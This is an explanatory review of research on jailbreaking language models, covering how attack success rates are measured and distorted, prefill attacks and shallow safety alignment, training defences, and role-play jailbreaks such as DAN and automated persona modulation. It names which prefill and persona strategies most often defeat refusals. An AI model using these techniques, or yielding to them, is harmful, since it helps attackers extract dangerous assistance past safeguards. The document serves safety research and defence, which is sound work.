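# How a Language Model's Context Affects Jailbreak Success: The Evidence and the Case for Testing Benign Drift

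## Jailbreaks, context and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to fulfil a request that its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request mostly unchanged and alter the text around it. They may begin the model's answer, give the model a role to play, attach a string of characters found by computer search, or place invented examples of compliance before the request. These methods all change the model's context, the text it conditions on when it writes, and someone designed each change to get past a refusal. A newer question is whether harmless conversation can also weaken refusals without anyone intending it to. Answering it requires comparing two attack success rates, so it matters how researchers measure those rates and how reliable they are.

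### How a chat model turns context into an answer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it draws less likely tokens more often, so the model can refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next.

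Chat software puts a whole conversation into a single sequence, with special markers between the parts. The system prompt comes first and usually holds instructions from whoever runs the service, for example that the model is a customer service assistant and should keep its replies short. User turns hold what the person types, and assistant turns hold the model's earlier replies. The context is all of this plus the part of the current reply generated so far, so when the model computes the tenth token of a reply, the first nine are also context.

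The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers can measure how far the point lies along any direction in that space. A refusal direction, for instance, separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to predict text. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the replies its developers want, including refusals of harmful prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce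 replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons to train the language model without a second model. Each method changes the probabilities of tokens given a context. A refusal is therefore a very likely continuation of certain contexts, and a different context can make it less likely.

Commercial services have defences besides safety training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lists access controls, monitoring, and classifiers that detect and block dangerous uses, and so defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Academic studies often run downloadable models without these additional defences. Their results describe the trained model and may be weak evidence about a finished product.

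### What counts as a success

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model fulfils. A judge decides what counts as fulfilling: a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written scoring rules. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out the common definition. For n requests, a judge J and at most K tries at each request,

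ASR(J, K) = (requests for which J accepts at least one of the K responses) ÷ n.

The attack success rate is a fraction of requests, and it can be high even when most individual responses are refusals. A trivial lapse also counts as much as a dangerous one. Anthropic has drafted a separate five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and one factor in it is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with available tools.

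The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases: any response that contains none of them counts as a success. What such a list measures is the non-refusal rate, the share of requests the model does not openly refuse, whether or not the answer is any use. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with two other judges. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The averages over the three models include these:

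| Method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Rated by rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Request unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack puts the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase list and last under the rubric. When the researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 merely translated the request back, neither refusing nor helping. The fiction attack scored zero under the classifier but over a third under the rubric, so the judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict. The rubric scores can't be assumed correct either, because Nguyen and colleagues had not checked that judge against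 human labels. Their reading of the actual responses, rather than the rubric score, discredits the 96%.

The bottom row is the baseline, the success rate of the same requests on the same model without the manipulation under test. Subtracting it from an attack's success rate shows how much the attack added. Under the rubric judge, an attack that searches for an adversarial suffix scored 34% on Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2. Vicuna fulfilled 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2 none, so the suffix added only 10 percentage points on Vicuna but 18 on Llama 2. The change in points is the better measure for causal questions, such as what a change of context does.

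### Why rates from different papers do not line up

If one paper reports an ASR of 65% and another reports 40%, the attacks may explain the difference. But the papers probably also used different requests, judges, attack settings and model versions, and any one of these can produce a gap of that size.

Test sets of "harmful" requests vary in how harmful they are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 requests that an earlier evaluation had written to represent breaches of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier evaluation had counted between 31% and 52% of the 160 as successes without any attack, depending on the model. Of the ten requests about political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless,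 and answering a harmless request is not a safety failure.

Judges err, and not evenly. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that a judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly accepts, then the rate a study can expect to report is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first model and mistakes 30% of failures for successes, the study would report a rate of 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second model, it would report 46%.

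*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, across several attacks and four models, and finds accuracy close to chance. The sample partly explains this result. Human labellers saw only responses that a first automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from apparent ones among flagged responses. This is still a serious problem, because those are the responses an ASR counts.

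Much stronger judges also disagree. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five recent models from five companies judge the same 6,840 attempts, which an earlier scorer had flagged during attacks on Anthropic's models. The share judged harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, depending on the model. Franco counted an attempt only if four of the five agreed, which keeps the standard constant within the study. The standard may still be wrong, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were incorrect.

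A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same response, since a language model judge samples its verdicts at random. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count an attack as successful. The ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, but the drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout, which suggests that this problem affects rankings within a study less than it affects absolute rates. The tests were small, though, and with a set of ten requests, one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

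Attack success rate also depends on the attack's own settings. In the PAIR attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR on one model, Mistral-7B, under nine settings, combining three sets of instructions for the rewriting model with one, two or three rounds. The best setting had a 69% success rate, and the average across settings was 39.7%. At least one setting succeeded on 88% of the requests. All three figures accurately describe PAIR against Mistral-7B, so when a paper reports only one, readers can't tell whether it is the best, average or combined rate.

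Attack success also varies by model version, and newer versions are not reliably safer. Franco ran two attack families with 7,826 harmful requests each against three Anthropic models. He confirmed success in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. These are shares of attempts, which is not quite the same as an ASR over requests. The model that wrote the attacks had changed before the Fable 5.1 round, so a better attacker may explain part of the 8.19%.

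Published ASRs can still be reproduced on average. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds published attacks from their papers. Over 30 attacks, the rerun rates differed from the published ones by an average of only 0.26 points, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. Problems arise when readers compare rates from different set-ups.

### Repeated tries

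The number of tries distorts comparisons more than anything else, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take a request that succeeds 5% of the time on a single try, and let the tries be independent. The chance that all of K tries fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself K times, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95^K.

If a plain request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten tries and 99.7% in 115, with the same request and the same model. A 99% success rate for an attack given 115 tries is therefore no evidence that the attack works if the baseline had only one try. The only fair baseline is the plain request, also given 115 tries.

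Published comparisons have gone wrong this way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2-13B for its own method, which varies the model's sampling settings, against 31% for a suffix attack. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. In their own test, they gave Llama 2-7B each of the 160 policy requests 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier evaluation had reached 88% with about as many tries. The judges in the two studies were not identical, and many of the requests were barely harmful, so 83% does not measure danger. Still, the best jailbreak added very little to the success rate that repeated sampling reached without one.

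Nguyen and colleagues found the same with plainly harmful requests. Llama 2-7B fulfilled none of their 50 requests on a single try, according to all three judges. After 100 tries at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, with the wording unchanged, the rate was 100% by the phrase list, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. An informal reading of the responses put it at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text, and repeated tries give the judge more chances to make such errors. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, independently each time, will count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries even if the model never complied. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that these errors inflated reported success rates most for attacks that rely on mass sampling. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

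The 99.7% in the worked example depends on every request having the same 5% chance. If one request in twenty always succeeded and the other nineteen never did, the single-try rate would still be 5%, and it would stay at 5% after 115 tries. Real test sets lie somewhere between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of chances across requests as a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β (this α is unrelated to the true success rate above). For a large number of tries N, the rate is then approximately

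ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With α = 0.4 and β = 7.6 the average single-try chance is again 5%, and 115 tries succeed on about two thirds of the requests. So a single-try rate cannot be converted into a many-try rate without knowing how the chances are spread, and two attacks can change places as tries accumulate. Feng and colleagues observed this on GPT-4.1-mini, where random changes to the letters of a request started behind a trained suffix generator and had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. Their formula is useful for prediction as well. From 100 tries per request it estimated the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for the usual extrapolation.

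### Context as a variable of its own

Most papers treat the ASR as depending on the model and the attack, and leave the rest of the context at a default, often empty. Machado and colleagues switched three parts of the prompt on and off in seven open models of up to eight billion parameters: a system prompt asking for harmless behaviour, an instruction about how the answer should begin, and the attack itself. Even small changes of this kind moved the success rate by statistically significant amounts, so a reported ASR is incomplete without the prompt that surrounded the request. The experiment did not test the effect of benign text, because the system prompt and the instruction both bear directly on refusal.

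A notation from Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, makes the missing term explicit: ASR(m, a, s), for model, attack and state. The state s is the operational state, the condition that prior context puts the model in before the harmful request arrives, and the conventional rate is the special case in which s is the default. With the model and the attack fixed, the effect of a context is

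ASR(m, a, s₁) − ASR(m, a, s₀),

in percentage points, where s₀ is the default state and s₁ the state after the context under test. The requests, the judge and the number of tries have to be the same on both sides. The attack may also be empty, and the difference then measures what the context does to a plain harmful request.

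## Prefilling the start of the model's answer

The part of a reply that a model has already generated belongs to its context, so anyone who can write that part can influence the rest. Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of the model's own answer and letting the model continue from them. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define it by comparison with ordinary generation. Call the request x and the tokens of the answer y₁, y₂ and so on, and let ~ stand for a random draw. Ordinarily the software draws every token, including the first, from the model's probabilities:

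yₜ ~ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

With a prefill, the user sets the first k tokens to a chosen sequence ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and the first token that comes from the model is number k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

Prefilling changes neither the request nor the model. The first k tokens take the place of the model's own output, and the model computes the next token from them in the same way regardless of who wrote them. A refusal would be an odd continuation of an opening that agrees to help, so the refusal words that safety training made very likely at the first position are much less likely at position k + 1.

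Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as producing structured output. A model keeps to JSON, a common data format, more reliably when its answer already starts in JSON than when it is instructed to use it (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*).

Whether someone can prefill depends on how they access the model. People who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, control the software that assembles the sequence and can write whatever they like into the assistant's turn. Visitors to a chat website can't, because the site lets them fill only the user's turns. Commercial programming interfaces vary. In early 2025, Li and colleagues confirmed that prefilling worked on six hosted models: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's later models, including GPT-4o, did not support it. Providers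 can add or withdraw the feature with any release, so this list may be out of date. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) mention several hosted services that offer prefilling, and advise the providers of closed models to sanitise or block what users write into the assistant's turn.

### Prefilling agreement and asking for it

A user can also ask the model to begin its answer in a certain way. This is much weaker than prefilling, because the model still generates the first token and can refuse. Li and colleagues measured the difference with the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely used test set, under four conditions. In the first, they only asked for a particular opening. In the second, they prefilled the answer with text unrelated to the request. In the third, they prefilled it with a fixed phrase of agreement. In the fourth, a second language model kept rewriting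 the prefill until it worked or the rounds ran out. A language model judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Opening requested | Irrelevant prefill | Fixed agreeing prefill | Rewritten prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 57.1 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4 | 6.2 | 48.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.2 | 1.9 | 36.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2 | 7.9 | 91.0 | 99.2 |
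| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8 | 3.5 | 12.1 | 22.7 |

The two middle columns make the most useful comparison, because the researchers put text in the same place in both conditions and changed only what it said. On DeepSeek V3, the agreeing text succeeded thirteen times as often as the irrelevant text. The effect of a prefill therefore comes mostly from its content, and little of it from the mere presence of text at the start of the answer. The last column is not comparable with the others, because the rewriting gave each request several tries.

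The experiment didn't test the plain request alone, so it can't show whether the irrelevant prefill raised success above the baseline. The irrelevant prefill succeeded more often than the requested opening on all six models, including on 32 requests against 2 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Perhaps any text in place of the first tokens weakens refusal slightly. Or perhaps asking for an agreeable opening makes a harmful request look more suspicious, which would put that condition's success rate below the baseline. The irrelevant prefill still failed on more than 92% of the requests. This is modest evidence against a large effect of harmless context, though the experiment tested text inside the answer, not a long harmless conversation before the request.

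Claude's low rates may be due to a separate filter that stops harmful output. Li and colleagues suspected one because Claude's answers to the rewritten prefills often broke off after a few words. If they are right, the rates in those two rows reflect Anthropic's whole service, not just the trained models.

### Why a few tokens have so much effect

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the usual explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the model's probabilities over the first few tokens of an answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. A model that gets past those tokens without refusing behaves much as it would have without the training.

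A line of arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let h be a complete harmful answer and h₁ its first token. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone. Without a prefill, the model then almost never gives the harmful answer, and it passes an ordinary safety test. But the second factor may be as high as before. When a prefill supplies h₁, the probability of the harmful answer depends only on that second factor.

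The usual training methods do little to reduce the second factor. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that starts to explain a crime and then refuses mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers the model itself produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what follows one.

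Qi and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Refusal openings also made the base version of Llama-2-7B much safer, although it has had no safety training. When the researchers prefilled its answers with various refusal phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the trained and base versions' probability distributions differed at each position of a harmful answer. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less later on.

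They then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the openings of harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The success rate was near zero for plain requests and rose to 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. So most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the explanation predicts.

However, shallow alignment can't fully explain how newer models respond to prefilling. Li and colleagues found that irrelevant openings worked less well than agreeing ones, and that the models they tested could usually still refuse after irrelevant text. If protection ended after the first few tokens, both kinds of opening should work about equally well. An agreeing prefill seems to succeed both because it replaces the tokens where refusal is most likely and because it makes helping the natural continuation.

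### A test on 50 open-weight models

Early studies of prefilling covered a few models and a few phrases. Struppek and colleagues, at the research non-profit FAR.AI, tried 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They chose 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This avoids the problem of test sets padded with borderline questions.

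A version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills. Each of the 23 strategies had five variants per request, giving 115 prefilled attempts at each request. For the baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Two classifiers judged every answer without seeing the prefill, and an answer counted as a success only if both accepted it. One of them rated how much the answer would help someone do harm, and the answer had to score at least four out of five.

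They report two rates. The first belongs to the best single strategy: the share of requests on which at least one of its five variants worked. To match it, they divided the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five and took the group with the most successes. The second is the share of requests on which any of the 115 tries worked. These are the results for six large recent models, in per cent:

| Model | Plain request, best group of five | Best single strategy | Plain request, all 115 tries | Any strategy |
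|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |

Repeated sampling can't explain the gap, because the prefilled and plain attacks had the same number of tries. On Kimi-K2-Thinking, prefilling raised the success rate over 115 tries by 91 percentage points, from 8.9% to 100%. This is unusually good evidence that a change of context causes compliance. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek-R1, where 115 plain tries already succeeded 83.2% of the time and left little room for an increase. The five-try results are more informative for that model and show a gain of 42.5 points.

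The same caution applies to the finding on model size. Struppek and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, and the final rates support this. In the Llama 3.1 Instruct family, at least one prefilling strategy worked on 98.3% of requests for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and on 97.2% for the one with 405 billion. But without prefilling, the success rate fell as the models grew, from 93.3% to 81.0% and then 67.0%. Prefilling added 5 points to the smallest model's rate and 30 points to the largest one's. The larger models refused plain requests more consistently, and prefilling removed that advantage. In one family of reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, even the final rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

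The content of the prefill mattered a great deal here too. A general phrase of agreement worked on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over the six models in the table. A phrase that agreed and named the subject of the request worked on 47.1%. The best strategy, at 73.7%, imitated an internal system message, and the next best cited invented scholarly work on the subject or announced a set of instructions. Prefills with reversed words or broken-up text did badly. These results fit with the failure of the irrelevant prefill. The closer the prefill is to the start of an actual harmful answer, the more often the model completes that answer.

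Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that the layout of the prefill can matter. They tested three simple variants of a compliant opening on 100 AdvBench requests and three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests. At least one of the three variants worked on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the standard version succeeded on 61% of requests, and a variant that differed only in punctuation and a line break succeeded on 98%. A low success rate with a single prefill is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

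Qwen3-8B was also the least likely of the three to comply with a plain request, so a low compliance rate without prefilling did not mean resistance to prefilling. Gemma-7B often began to go along with the prefill, then stopped and refused, sometimes in the middle of an otherwise smooth answer. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis have no firm explanation for this, but it is the behaviour that training against prefilling is meant to produce.

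### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and an attacker can prefill either part. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the start of the reasoning. When attacks on the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, GLM and Kimi models succeeded, the harmful content typically appeared in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the harmful content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. An evaluation of only the final answers would have recorded many of these attacks as refusals.

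Two reasoning models held up better than the rest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejected requests when the prefill was in its reasoning, and all 23 strategies together succeeded on 25.1% of them. The rate rose to 100% when the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and prefilled the final answer instead. Without any prefill, 115 tries succeeded on 29.6% of requests when the reasoning stage was empty, compared with 0.6% when the model reasoned normally. So changing the format of the context, without adding harmful or agreeing text, was enough to weaken refusal in this model. But the researchers deliberately removed a step that the model relies on, so the test doesn't represent ordinary conversation well. The success rate against DeepSeek-R1 instead fell from 83.2% with reasoning to 14.0% without it, at least partly because the judges no longer had a reasoning stage to find harmful content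 in.

The other was Qwen3-Next Thinking, whose best single strategy reached only 32.4%. How robust the model appears depends heavily on the judging rule. With one classifier alone, the best strategy would have reached 87.7%, and with the other, 97.2%. The reported figure is much lower because the two classifiers seldom accepted the same answer. Struppek and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, and the gap between it and the single-classifier figures is a reason to take that description literally.

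Prefills that imitated how each model usually begins its reasoning raised the jailbreak success rate for a single strategy to 92.2% on GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Cutting the reasoning short after the prefill raised the rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 83.8%.

A prefilled answer can be less competent than a normal one. GPT-OSS-120B scored 10 to 54 percentage points lower on a mathematics test under almost all the strategies when its reasoning was left empty, whereas the Qwen3-Next models lost little under most of them. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most of their requests were for general information that needs little reasoning. Their rates measure how often the models give detailed help, but are weaker evidence of how dangerous that help would be.

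### Training models to resist

If safety training stops too early in the answer, one remedy is to extend it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, even partway through a harmful answer. Half of the training cases included a harmful opening of 1 to 100 tokens, and the rest had none. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The attack's success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

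The training also helped against attacks that don't write any of the model's answer. The success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% when an attacker sampled repeatedly under varied settings, and from 36.5% to 18.4% when an attacker added optimised strings to the request. This supports the idea that several jailbreaks exploit shallow alignment in the same way, by making the model more likely to start its answer without refusing, a start that a prefill supplies directly.

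Recovery training gave near-complete protection against short prefills but was much less effective against longer ones. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled answers with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text and looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens. After 500 tokens of prefill, the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in each of four test sets. A version with the kind of recovery training Qi and colleagues introduced refused 47.0% to 61.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens.

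These refusal rates measure how far into an answer the training still has an effect. But a model that does not refuse within 50 tokens has not necessarily given useful help. The test is also an unrealistic attack, because anyone who can write 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has a good part of it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models can still recognise harm after a long prefill. When they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, many models refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier that read the activations at those markers could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The model's internal state therefore still distinguishes a harmful answer while the model is continuing it, but the prefill apparently stops the model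 from using that information to refuse. Companies that host their own models can use this finding as a practical defence, but a person who runs an open-weight model can leave the check out.

Developers can also train models to resist unsafe answers beyond the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. It reports about three times as much total suppression with the staged method on all three models tested. Between token positions 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. The models trained with the staged method were also more robust to prefilling, which fits the shallow-alignment account.

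Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, take a different approach, which works on the refusal directions in a model's activations. They observed that removing one such direction is enough to disable refusal in many models, and that various jailbreaks weaken it. They therefore train the model to have several independent ways to refuse. In each of ten rounds, they find the direction on which refusal currently depends, remove it from the activations along with any found earlier, and train the model to refuse without them. In engineering, a "fail-closed" system is one that defaults to the safe state when a part breaks.

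After this training, the average success rate of six attacks that change only the request was 1.6% across five models. The training was less effective against prefilling. When Coalson and Hong prefilled between 5 and 25 tokens of an agreeing answer, the training lowered the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate after training was at most 5.5% at every prefill length for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B.

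Yet the training had worked best against the other attacks on Llama3-8B. The model fulfilled none of the plain harmful requests and an average of 0.5% under the six attacks. Even with all ten refusal directions removed, it fulfilled 1%. Its refusal was redundant in the way Coalson and Hong intended, but a few agreeing tokens at the start of the answer still bypassed it. For this model at least, prefilling probably does not work just by suppressing the refusal directions that the training multiplied. A low success rate under one change of context is therefore weak evidence of safety under another, even when the training was meant to make refusal robust in general.

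## Giving the model or the user a role

Role framing means telling the model to answer as a certain character, or telling it that the user holds a certain position. Unlike prefilling, it requires only text that anyone can type. Many jailbreaks also add a fictional scene. Studies often call all of this "role-play", although a character, a scene and a claimed position change different things.

A prompt can give the model a character, such as a ruthless propagandist, which changes who is supposed to be speaking. It can set a fictional scene, such as a novel or a briefing in an invented military exercise, which changes what the answer is supposed to be for. It can also claim a position for the user, which changes what the model is told about the person asking. Someone who claims to be testing the defences of their own server may be telling the truth, so the request may be harmless. A model that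 helps because it accepts a false claim makes a different mistake from one that helps because it is playing a villain.

"You are a chemist" is a form of role framing because it gives the model a character. Without the harmful request, it is benign context, since it contains no harmful request, harmful content or instruction to ignore a rule. The role stops being benign once the prompt adds that this chemist despises the law. "I am a chemist" is a claim about the user instead, and may be a good reason to give a fuller answer.

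Harmless expert roles seem to do little on their own. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave open models one of 275 roles with an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. They measured how close each model was to its default assistant character along a direction in its activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. Harmful answers were more common after roles that moved the model further from that default, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Roles that kept it close to the default, such as researcher and lawyer, very rarely led to harmful answers, so the same is probably true of chemist. The content of the role also mattered, because "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the default.

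### From "Do Anything Now" to automated personas

The best-known role prompt is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which tells ChatGPT to become a character free of its developer's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The first DAN prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games, which makes them hard to filter out.

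The researchers tested 55 of these prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, on six models with 390 questions. The families included DAN, its variants and other tricks, so the results describe handwritten jailbreaks in general. The best prompt succeeded 99.8% of the time on GPT-3.5. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These rates overstate what the prompts added. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without any jailbreak, partly because the set included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material. With the 55 jailbreak prompts, it answered 68.5% on average, an increase of 27.5 percentage points. In some categories, such as political lobbying, the model answered less often with the prompts than without them. For example, one role led it to decline a request for campaign emails because writing them was not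 that character's purpose.

OpenAI soon added a safeguard. On the ChatGPT version of November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The safeguard probably detected particular wordings, and the model remained vulnerable to the same kind of role when it was reworded.

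Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used GPT-4 to write the roles. For each of 43 kinds of harm, it generated five characters who would be willing to help and three prompts for each character. The researchers sampled three answers per prompt and, as a baseline, 20 answers per question without a role. With a role, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B. These are shares of all answers, so the number of tries doesn't inflate them. In a check against 300 human labels, the judge missed about a third of harmful answers, which suggests that the true rates were higher.

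The low baseline is partly misleading, though, because many of the questions are mild on their own. One is how someone might spread their perspective widely, which becomes a request for disinformation only when the model is playing an aggressive propagandist. Without the role, a model can answer harmlessly and has no reason to refuse. So Shah and colleagues measured how often a role makes an answer harmful rather than how often it overcomes a refusal.

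Fixed templates now fail almost completely against some commercial models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, six fixed methods, including DAN-style role-play and several ways of encoding the request, together produced confirmed harmful answers in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Persuasive rewording fitted to each request did better, although it also had only one turn and no feedback from the target. It used appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical cases, and succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The results don't separate role-play from the other forms of persuasion, but they show that a model that resists old templates isn't necessarily resistant to framing in general.

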